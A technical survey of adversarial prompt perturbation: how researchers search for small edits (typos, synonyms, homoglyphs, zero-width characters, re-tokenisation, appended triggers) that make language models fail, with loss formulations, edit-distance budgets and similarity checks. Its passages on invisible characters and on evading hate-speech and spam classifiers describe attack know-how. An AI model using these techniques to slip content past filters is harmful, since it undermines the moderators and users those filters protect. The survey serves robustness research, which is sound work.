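# Adversarial prompt perturbation: small changes to a prompt, chosen to make a language model fail

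## What does it mean to perturb a prompt adversarially?

A prompt is the text given to a language model. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to that text that somebody has searched for because it makes the model fail. The failures are ordinary mistakes, such as a misjudged film review, a wrong sum or a false answer to an exam question. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 per cent probability, but rated it negative with 100 per cent probability after "spotless" replaced "perfect".

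The idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers give wrong labels by changing pixels in ways barely noticeable to a person. They called the altered images adversarial examples. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such changes as "intentionally worst-case" and gave a one-step method for producing them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) applied the method to text in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. By changing about 9 words in film reviews that averaged 71, they made a small network misclassify all 2,000 of them. The network had been trained on those reviews and classified only 78 per cent of unseen, unaltered reviews correctly, so the result is better evidence that the method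 works than that the network was hard to fool.

Work on the prompts of large language models came later, and not all of it is about attackers. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses adversarially chosen changes to simulate the typos and odd phrasings of ordinary users.

### From a text to a number

A search needs a number to push up or down, and a language model supplies one. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, where every token has its own list of numbers, and from these it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. For an answer y made of several tokens y1, y2, …, yT, the probabilities multiply:

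P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, −log P(y | x). If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If a reworded prompt lowers the probability to 0.2, the loss rises to about 1.61.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into the calculation. Each slope measures how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Training a model uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, while an adversarial search keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input.

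### The constrained problem

Write x0 for the original prompt, x for the changed one and y for the correct answer. A searcher who will accept any wrong answer has this problem:

maximise −log P(y | x) over x, subject to d(x, x0) ≤ ε and x being a valid text

Here d is some measure of distance between two prompts and ε is the budget, the largest distance allowed. The prompts that satisfy both conditions make up the constraint set. This version of the problem is untargeted. In the targeted version the searcher picks a particular wrong answer y* beforehand and makes it likely:

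minimise −log P(y* | x) over x, subject to the same conditions

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains its method of finding harmful rewordings with the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", whose correct answer is 12. An untargeted search looks for a rewording that produces any other answer, while a targeted search looks for one that produces a particular wrong answer, such as 48, which comes from doubling 24 instead of halving it. Untargeted attacks are generally easier, as *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) notes, since every wrong answer counts. Liang and colleagues run a targeted search, but they reduce this difference in difficulty by choosing as y* the wrong option to which the model already assigns the highest probability. Because their questions are multiple-choice, y* is a single token such as "B", and the product above has only one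 factor.

An attack can raise the loss without changing the model's answer. If the probability of 12 falls from 0.9 to 0.5, no other answer can overtake it. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, therefore minimise a margin loss: the model's score for the correct label, minus its highest score for any wrong label, plus a constant κ, with negative values set to zero. This loss reaches zero exactly when some wrong label leads by at least κ. The choice of loss may matter little for classifiers. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) ran all its attacks with a margin loss of this kind and again with one minus the probability of the true label, and found no difference.

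The untargeted loss is a less reliable guide for longer answers, because it lowers the probability of one particular wording. In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) show a news summariser whose output after an attack shared no words with its original output but may still have been a correct summary, so somebody has to check whether the new answer is wrong.

### Pixels and words

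Liang and colleagues compare the image problem with the text problem, and the two formulations are almost identical. Each has a loss, a limit on distance from the original, and a requirement that the result be a valid image or a valid prompt, but the symbols can stand for different things in the two problems.

An image is a long list of pixel values, for instance between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and x0 + δ is plain addition, pixel by pixel. The distance can be the largest change to any one pixel. Under that limit Goodfellow and colleagues compute

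δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels)

which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known illustration ε is 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier's label changes all the same. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round. They fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest δ that would produce it.

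Papers on text often keep the notation; Zhu and colleagues write x + δ for a perturbed sentence. In a prompt, x + δ is shorthand for "the text after the edit", because an edit can't be literal addition. Tokens come from a fixed list, a point halfway between two embeddings generally belongs to no token, and an edit may change the length of the text.

Distance is as hard to define for text as addition is. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that text has no canonical metric, and that a reader will generally notice even one altered character. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings are never wholly indistinguishable. We therefore can't require a change to text to be invisible. Counting edits isn't an adequate substitute,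 because, as Guo and colleagues point out, inserting "not" edits only one token but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Which changed prompts are fair tests

Four altered versions of the question about p show what goes wrong. The paraphrase and the changed equation come from Liang and colleagues.

| Version | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | 12 |
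| Typo | Waht is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | 12 |
| Paraphrase | If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 12 |
| Changed question | What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | 8 |
| Padding | What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? xq7#vb kk2 | 12, if the reader ignores the tail |

The changed question does not test robustness, because its correct answer is 8. If an experimenter carelessly keeps 12 as the expected answer, a model that correctly replies 8 will be marked wrong. Of the four versions, this one is the closest to the original by number of edits, since it changes only one character, while the paraphrase replaces most of the sentence. A semantic similarity score would also place "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" close together. For this reason, Liang and colleagues require semantic equivalence, a yes-or-no condition under which each prompt must entail the other and both must have the same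 correct answer.

Michel and colleagues had reached a similar rule for machine translation, where a fair perturbation preserves the meaning of the source sentence and destroys the meaning of the translation. One attack described by Henderson and colleagues breaks this rule. It aimed to make a translator produce the German for "dog sits". The search edited an English sentence about a toddler cooking until it mentioned a dog and the word "sit". The German translation then included a sitting dog, so the attack achieved its aim even though the translator had made no mistake.

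Preserving a prompt's meaning is only a proxy for keeping its correct answer the same, which is what matters. Morris and colleagues imagine a task of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A small edit may also change the correct label of a review that is almost evenly split between praise and complaint, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right.

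The paraphrase meets every condition. The typo preserves the question, and whether to allow it depends on the purpose of the experiment. Zhu and colleagues include typos because users make them, whereas Liang and colleagues want prompts that read as coherent language and treat misspelling as a possible breach of that requirement. Padding is the most doubtful of the versions that keep the answer at 12. It is a reasonable test for a system where strangers can insert text, but hardly anyone types such an ending by accident, so a failure on it is little evidence about everyday use. A prefix that tells the model to answer falsely is an even worse test, because a model that gives a wrong answer is then following the prompt.

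### One question, one instruction or a free string

So far the search has changed a single question. Many applications place a fixed instruction, say "Solve the equation and give only the number", in front of a stream of different questions, and then the instruction itself is worth perturbing. Write s0 for the original instruction, s for the changed one, and q1, …, qN for the questions with correct answers y1, …, yN. Zhu and colleagues add up the losses:

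maximise the sum over i of −log P(yi | s, qi), subject to d(s, s0) ≤ ε

They argue that a bad instruction does more damage than a bad question, since it can spoil the answer to every question that follows it. It also takes more computation to find, because each candidate has to be run through the data. Their searches took about a hundred passes on average, so they used samples of their datasets. A sum over all the questions can also rise a great deal because of a few of them, while most of the answers stay correct.

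Another approach adds a string to the prompt without changing the original text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) searches for one string that, added to every input in a dataset, minimises the loss for a target class. The result x need not be close to x0, since the edit distance between them is the length of the added string. The objective also doesn't prevent the string from being nonsense or changing the prompt's meaning. Longer triggers work better but are more conspicuous. This report treats such methods mainly as optimisers, and their output counts as a perturbation in the strict sense only if it also fits the budget and leaves the correct answer unchanged.

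### Keeping the search within its limits

In the TextAttack software, Morris and colleagues split every attack into a goal function that checks whether the model has failed, a transformation that proposes edits, a set of constraints, and a search method that chooses among the proposed edits. The constraints can be applied at several points in an attack.

The most direct way is to test each candidate the search proposes and discard those that fail. The final prompt is then as good as the test, but the search may waste much of its effort on candidates it discards. Liang and colleagues save money by first finding which rewordings raise the probability of the wrong answer, then sending only those to the more expensive language model that checks equivalence.

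A penalty folds the distance into the objective. In the untargeted form of Guo and colleagues, with their margin loss written as L, the problem becomes

minimise L(x) + λ × d(x, x0)

where λ sets the price of moving away from the original. If d has a gradient, the search can follow the slope of both terms at once. The weakness is that a price is not a prohibition: a prompt may stray far from x0 if the gain in the loss pays for it. Much depends on λ, and Szegedy and colleagues, who used a penalty for images, had to solve the problem over and over with different weights. A final filter can catch offenders. Guo and colleagues mention that option and do not use it.

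The remaining approach is to generate only candidates that the rules allow. Michel and colleagues attacked translation models by replacing single words. With no restriction, the search turned the French for "Why do this?" into something that began with "building". When they limited replacements to the ten words with the nearest embeddings, the result was "interrogate", and when they allowed only swapped letters, it was "Puorquoi". "Interrogate" obeys the nearest-embedding rule but still ruins the sentence, so this approach is safe only if every candidate the rule allows is acceptable. Many methods combine approaches. Liang and colleagues, for example, use one language model to propose equivalent rewordings and another to reject the bad ones.

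### What the searcher can see

A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A searcher with grey-box access gets only output probabilities, but can still try a prompt and see how likely the wrong answer has become, as Liang and colleagues do. A searcher with black-box access sees only the text of the reply. Papers use these terms loosely, and many call a method black-box if it doesn't use gradients, even when it relies on probabilities at every step.

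Someone with little access to one model can also develop prompts on another and then try them on the first. Guo and colleagues optimise against a model they hold and test the results on a second one, from which they need only the predicted label. Zhu and colleagues found a direct search on GPT-4 too costly, so they tested it with prompts they had found for ChatGPT. An attack's success rate also means little without some measure of effort, such as a limit on queries. The attack in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* may query its target up to 200 times per text during training and 2,000 times during evaluation.

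### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of originally correct cases that the search turns into failures within the constraints. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test cases that the model still gets right after the search has done its worst. If the search runs on every case that was correct to begin with, the two are linked:

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

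Morris and colleagues report that a small sentiment classifier had an accuracy of 77.3 per cent. An attack that replaces words with synonyms reduced its accuracy to 2.2 per cent, a success rate of about 97 per cent. An attack that misspells a limited number of words reduced it to 59.0 per cent, a success rate of about 24 per cent.

The success rates of two attacks are comparable only if both attacks work under the same constraints. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on meaning and grammar for one synonym attack but kept its search procedure, its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20 per cent.

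An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts per question. Liang and colleagues report ASR@K, the share of questions on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. An attempt that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 79 per cent chance of working at least once in 30 independent tries. Models usually draw their tokens at random according to the probabilities, so they can sometimes get even an unaltered question wrong. With Llama-3-3B, a small open model, 48 per cent of the original questions counted as successes by their definition within 30 attempts, although the model had ranked the correct option first on all of them. The effect of a perturbation is therefore the rise above that baseline.

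### Searching compared with random noise

Calling a prompt perturbation "adversarial" means that a search found it and that it does more harm than random changes of the same size. A model's failure on a perturbed prompt isn't enough to show this, because the model may just be bad with messy text. For images, the difference between adversarial and random changes is very large. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a classifier still got 51 per cent right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

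Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. Changes of the same size but with random signs mostly cancel out. For 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and weights all of size 0.1, the aligned change raises the total by 7.84, while random signs typically shift it by about 0.28.

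Text can be changed only in a few large steps, not hundreds of tiny ones, so the argument does not carry over directly and needs to be tested by experiment. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. They picked token positions at random, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements for each, then tried them and kept the one that raised the loss most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 5 per cent of tokens changed, the loss of the smallest GPT-2 rose from 3.92 to 5.38 under the search and to 4.81 under the control. At 30 per cent, the figures were 11.03 and 8.52. The search did more damage than the control in all six models. However, these models are small, and the loss measures how badly they predict encyclopaedia text, not how many questions they get wrong. The replacements also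 did not have to preserve meaning.

The control columns show that random tokens alone accounted for more than half of the rise. Random changes also harm newer models. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that they cut the accuracy of GPT-5-nano by about 7 per cent of its baseline, and *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that greater scale alone does not fully solve the problem. An experiment therefore needs a random control of the same size to show how much of the harm came from the search.

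## What does a limit on edit distance allow?

Edit distance is the most literal measure of how much a prompt has changed. It is the smallest number of edits that turn one string into another. In the usual version, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in the 1960s, an edit inserts, deletes, or substitutes one character, and each edit counts as 1. A limit of ε = 2 allows every string that can be made from the original prompt with at most two edits, even if the edits change its meaning.

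### Working out a distance

A computer finds the distance by solving the problem for the beginnings of the two strings and extending the answer one character at a time. Write a and b for the strings, and D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. All other values follow from

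D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the i-th character of a equals the j-th character of b, and 1 otherwise. The options are a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution (or no edit at all, when c = 0). For "What" and the typo "Waht", the table comes out like this:

| | (empty) | W | a | h | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
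| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| t | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each cell depends only on the cell above it, the cell to its left, and the cell diagonally up and to the left. For example, "Wh" becomes "Wa" with one substitution, so the cell in row h, column a holds 1. The bottom right cell holds the distance between the full words, which is 2.

Levenshtein distance counts the swap of two neighbouring characters as two edits, even when it is a single typing slip. Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts it as one, by adding the swap as a fourth kind of edit. In the table, this adds the option D(i−2, j−2) + 1 wherever the last two characters of one beginning are those of the other in reverse. It applies in row a, column h, where the value falls from 2 to 1, and the value in the corner then falls to 1 as well. Frederick Damerau included swaps because he found,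 studying spelling errors in an information-retrieval system in 1964, that more than 80 per cent consisted of a single insertion, deletion, substitution or swap.

The extra option never edits a pair again after swapping it, so it can overestimate the distance. For "CA" and "ABC" it gives 3, although the true distance is 2 (swap to "AC", then insert "B"). Typing errors rarely involve such a sequence.

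### How many prompts lie within reach

A prompt of 100 characters has up to 19,196 strings one edit away, if the alphabet has 96 characters, roughly what an English keyboard can produce. Each of the 100 positions can take 95 other characters, which gives 9,500 substitutions. An insertion can put any of the 96 characters in any of 101 gaps. That makes 9,696 combinations, but 100 are duplicates, because typing a second "l" before or after an existing "l" gives the same string, so insertions produce 9,596 strings. Deletions add up to 100 more, fewer if the prompt has double letters.

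The order of two edits usually makes no difference, so the number of strings two edits away is about half of 19,196 squared, or 184 million. A searcher who can test 100 prompts a second would need just over three minutes to test every string one edit away and about three weeks to test every string two edits away.

These figures depend on the size of the alphabet. Computers store text in Unicode, a standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives a total of 143,859 characters. If an attacker can use all of them, the same prompt has about 29 million neighbours at a distance of one.

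### Characters, words and tokens

The same recurrence works if the symbols are words or tokens instead of characters, but the number of edits can differ widely. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" takes one edit in words and six in characters. Even a one-token limit allows many prompts. If the 100-character prompt is 25 tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, substituting a single token gives 6.4 million possible prompts.

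In the other direction, a single wrong letter can cause several token edits. Most language models cut up text by byte-pair encoding. Its vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes, and training repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into the smallest units and applies the merges in the order it learned them. A common word ends up as one token. If a letter is wrong, some pair that a merge needs is missing, and the word stays in pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the output of a real tokenizer for the word "development":

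| Spelling | Character edits (Levenshtein) | Tokens | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| development | 0 | development | 0 |
| develoment | 1 | de, vel, oment | 3 |
| develfopment | 1 | dev, elf, op, ment | 4 |
| develpoment | 2 | de, vel, p, oment | 4 |

After any of these typos the model no longer receives the embedding of "development" at all, only those of the fragments.

How a word is split into tokens depends on the tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that were identical except for their tokenizers. One of their examples is the Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour"), misspelt as "saatdeki". The Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits the correct spelling into sa, atte, ki and the misspelling into sa, at, deki, so the boundaries move but the number of tokens stays the same. BLOOM's tokenizer does better with the misspelling,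 because it then isolates "saat", the Turkish for "hour". ByT5 treats each byte as a token, so a wrong English letter changes only one token.

An edit can also do harm without splitting a word into more tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of the 14 models answered incorrectly, although both spellings are single tokens. The edit distance is 1 whether measured in characters, words or tokens.

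### Setting the budget

An example command in TextAttack's documentation limits the edit distance to 12 and the share of words changed to 75 per cent. A fixed limit such as 12 allows a much larger proportional change in a short prompt than in a long one. The question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" has 34 characters, so 12 edits can alter about a third of it. In a document of 10,000 characters, 12 edits affect only about 0.1 per cent of the text, but they may all fall on the one sentence that asks the question. A limit proportional to length allows even more edits to that sentence in long prompts. For example, 5 per cent of 2,000 characters is 100 edits, enough to overwrite a short question completely.

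A per-word limit spreads the edits across more words. *BadNL* (2020), which is about planting hidden triggers in training data, allows at most three edits within a changed word. Three edits usually leave a long word recognisable, but they can turn any three-letter word into any other three-letter word. It therefore makes sense that TextAttack's recipe for simulating common typos sets a minimum word length as well as a maximum number of changed words.

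A limit on the number of edits per step can still allow a large total change, because edits can add up over many steps. In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) had three open models repeatedly edit posts until a hate-speech classifier missed them, with up to 50 updates per post. In some runs they allowed at most 10 edits per step, so a post could in principle end up 500 edits from the original. The successful posts in those runs ended 14 to 16 edits away on average. The limit reduced the success rate of one model, OpenChat 3.5, from 97 to 45 per cent. That model had averaged 55 edits without the limit and sometimes rewrote whole sentences.

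Struppek and colleagues also report distance relative to length:

ratio = 1 − distance / (length of x0 + length of x)

Their limited runs with the model Mistral-7B have an average ratio of about 90 per cent, which for two strings of equal length means edits to about one character in five. The ratio understates the change because the formula divides by the combined length of both strings, so even equal-length strings with nothing in common score 50 per cent.

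### Close in edits, far in meaning

As the changed equation showed, a single edit can alter the correct answer. Here are several changes to the question about p, ordered by edit distance in characters:

| Changed prompt | Character edits | Word edits | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, cut into different tokens | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| "2p" becomes "3p" | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The "a" in "value" becomes a Cyrillic "а" | 1 | 1 | 12 |
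| "What" becomes "Waht" | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| The nonsense "xq7#vb kk2" follows the question | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| What is the capital of France? | 17 | 6 | Paris |
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 26 | 7 | 12 |

No value of ε separates the rows where the answer stays the same from those where it changes. A limit large enough to allow the paraphrase also allows the question about France, which is closer to the original in both characters and words.

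Morris and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?". Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four character edits and alters the meaning. Their example of excessive edit distance, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", takes nine edits, but a patient reader can still recover the original.

### Changes that a reader cannot see

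The Cyrillic "а" in the table looks the same as the Latin letter in most fonts, but it is a different character with a different number. Boucher and colleagues studied four ways of changing the stored text without visibly changing the display. A searcher can insert characters that have no width, or replace letters with look-alikes from other scripts (homoglyphs). Control characters that set the direction of writing can make text stored in one order appear in another. In one of their examples, the screen shows "account 1234" while the stored digits are 4321, and a translation model put 4321 in its French output. The fourth method inserts a letter followed by a backspace. The display removes the letter, but the model still receives it.

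When a model's vocabulary lacks an invisible or look-alike character, the tokenizer may replace it with a placeholder for unknown text. An invisible character inside a word can also break up the word, much as a typo does. In 2021, replacing one letter in "paypal" with a look-alike made Google Translate output the Russian word for "father".

Boucher and colleagues limited each attack to a set number of operations, from zero to five. One operation adds one invisible character, replaces one letter, inserts a two-character deletion pair, or inserts a ten-character reordering sequence. Five operations can therefore involve anywhere from 5 to 50 characters, and a Levenshtein limit of 5 would rule out even one reordering. On a classifier with three possible labels, attacks with five operations produced the chosen label in up to 80 per cent of cases. With no operations the rate was about a third,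 because one of the three targets was always the correct label. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the other models, probably because those models' tokenizers discard them.

Later models also vary in how much accuracy they lose. In *TokSuite*, look-alike letters in English questions reduced accuracy by an average of 11 per cent of its original level, with losses from 3 to 28 per cent depending on the tokenizer. Zero-width characters reduced accuracy by 24 per cent in Farsi but caused no average loss in Chinese. Native speakers prepared these changes without searching for the most harmful ones, so an adversarial search might well do more damage. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many look-alikes and restore the ordinary character. Its method searches for exceptions, such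 as a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily but most of the models cannot identify when asked. This is indirect evidence of harm, since a model that can't identify an isolated symbol may still infer it from the rest of a question.

Edit distance can be large even when nothing visible has changed. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 zero-width characters and notes that a sentence can hold any number of them. Boucher and colleagues print a string that looks like "123" but contains 100 characters. They also mention measuring the largest pixel difference between images of the two displayed texts, which is close to how researchers measure changes to pictures. By that measure, the 97 invisible characters add no distance.

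Boucher and colleagues based a defence on the same idea, turning each altered text into an image and running character-recognition software on it before translation. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alikes, but it lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2 per cent. Deleting zero-width characters takes less computation, but it isn't always safe because Farsi spelling uses some of them.

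### The same string in different tokens

A typo changes a word's spelling and usually also makes the tokenizer split the word into unfamiliar pieces. To separate the two effects, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) pairs each misspelt word with the same word spelt correctly but split into the same number of tokens. For example, "young" is normally one token and the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", so the control splits "young" into "y" and "oung". The control's text is identical to the original, so its edit distance is zero.

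This is possible because a vocabulary that contains "young" also contains shorter pieces that spell it. The tokenizer always divides a given text the same way, called the canonical tokenisation, but the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the length of the text. For example, the Llama 3 tokenizer divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" is equally valid (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*).

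Measuring such changes requires an edit distance on tokens. Geh and colleagues count each inserted token as 1 and each deletion as 0, so the distance from p, enguin to peng, uin is 2. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure. In its example, the distance from "revolution" to re, v, ol, ution is 4. The distance in the other direction is only 1, so, unlike Levenshtein distance, this measure depends on direction.

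Steger and colleagues state the adversarial problem for multiple-choice questions as follows. Let T(x) be the set of all tokenisations v of the question x, and z(v) the probability that the model gives an answer after reading v:

maximise (highest z(v) of any wrong answer) − (z(v) of the right answer) over v in T(x)

The text x stays fixed throughout, and only its division into tokens changes.

Even without a search, the division affects the answers. Geh and colleagues sampled 128 tokenisations at each distance for 15 questions and found that the accuracy of three small models fell smoothly as the distance grew. Fifteen questions are few, but Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran a much larger test with 20 benchmarks. These are the average shares of their original performance that three instruction-tuned models kept:

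| Model | Random tokenisation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The losses are modest for the best of the three, substantial for the weakest, and larger on some tasks than on others. Steger and colleagues report a 29.8 per cent reduction in accuracy for a one-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained on puzzles about the letters inside words. Dividing text into tokens differently can also improve accuracy. The Llama tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

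Whether this counts as a perturbation of a prompt depends on the searcher's access to the model. Somebody who runs an open model can feed it any token sequence. A service that accepts only strings tokenises them itself, so a user can't send it the altered token sequence, and Geh and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks the method.

### Where an edit limit fits

An edit limit is a reasonable model of typing errors. Given Damerau's finding, a limit of one edit per affected word covers most of them, if swapping two adjacent letters counts as one edit. The limit still needs an exception for numbers and other short strings that determine the correct answer, since typing 3 instead of 2 is an ordinary error.

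An edit limit also suits attacks on filters, where the sender wants software to misjudge a message that people can still understand. Morris and colleagues consider such a limit useful when an attacker is willing to misspell words, and note that readers sometimes don't mind altered text. People who download a pirated document, for example, may know that somebody changed it and care only that they can read it. For spam, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that invisible and look-alike characters survive transmission by text message and appear identically on Android and iOS phones. In that setting, a tight limit makes sense for visible edits, but invisible edits need a separate rule because adding more of them doesn't make the message harder to read.

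An edit limit also defines an exact, finite set of prompts for a given alphabet, which makes it possible to prove guarantees about all of them. It is the wrong limit for testing whether a model answers consistently when people phrase a question differently. Two phrasings of the same question may be dozens of edits apart, and a limit that large would also allow many different questions.

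## How can a search check that the meaning has not changed?

An edit limit treats a paraphrase as a large change and a new number as a small one. A search that has to keep the question the same therefore needs a measure of meaning, and most such measures compare embeddings. The usual comparison between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u1 × v1 + u2 × v2 + … + un × vn) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

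Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The searcher picks a minimum, often written τ, and discards every candidate that scores below it.

### Comparing words

The loosest check compares only the old word with its replacement. Ordinary word vectors are poorly suited to this because software learns them from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar contexts. In 2016 Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues published counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart. Two well-known synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, take their replacements from neighbours in this adjusted space. Morris and colleagues give the minimum cosine similarity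 as 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for GeneticAttack. They chose 0.9 after running their own tests with people. Some papers set a maximum straight-line distance instead. For vectors of length 1 the two rules are equivalent, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same as a maximum distance of about 0.45.

Counter-fitting can't distinguish between the senses of a word, because the word has the same vector in every sentence. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "china" to "porcelain" in a customer's complaint about importing cables from the US and China.

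### Comparing sentences

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one embedding, so it can take context into account. Developers commonly test encoders on the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, which contains sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The encoder in TextFooler reaches a correlation of 0.782 with those ratings, and a version of the language model BERT tuned for the task reaches 0.865. Even a perfect correlation would not make an encoder's similarity score a test of equivalence. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) converts the benchmark's ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in something important.

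Cosine similarity can rank two prompts in the wrong order. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers for each prompt, one for the subject, one for the style of wording and one for the number in front of p. The values below are invented, and each vector has length √26.

| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | (4, 3, 1) | 1 |
| What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | (4, 3, −1) | (16 + 9 − 1) / 26 = 0.92 |
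| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | (5, 0, 1) | (20 + 0 + 1) / 26 = 0.81 |

A minimum of 0.9 would accept the changed question and reject the paraphrase. The answer depends on the coefficient, but the coefficient adds little to the total.

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares texts token by token. A language model gives every token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. For each of the m tokens in the original, the method finds the most similar token in the changed text, then averages:

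R = (1/m) × sum over i of max over j of cos(ui, vj)

A second average, P, starts from the tokens of the changed prompt, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R). R tends to fall when the changed prompt leaves something out, and P tends to fall when it adds something. There is no standard threshold because the scores depend on the model that supplies the embeddings. Guo and colleagues include BERTScore in their penalty without setting a cut-off. Averaging also hides small changes. If 11 of 12 tokens match perfectly and "2" matches "3" at 0.8, R is still 0.98.

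### Similar sentences with different answers

Real encoders make the same mistake as the invented one. Cao took the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 for similarity, and a negated version of the headline. Of nine embedding models, eight placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. Four of the nine:

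| Model | Cosine with the paraphrase | Cosine with the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a larger test, Cao used the benchmark's training pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher. On average, the models scored the paraphrase higher than the negation in 77 per cent of cases. The range of cosine scores also differs between models. The E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people considered unrelated, so a threshold tuned on one encoder is of little use on another.

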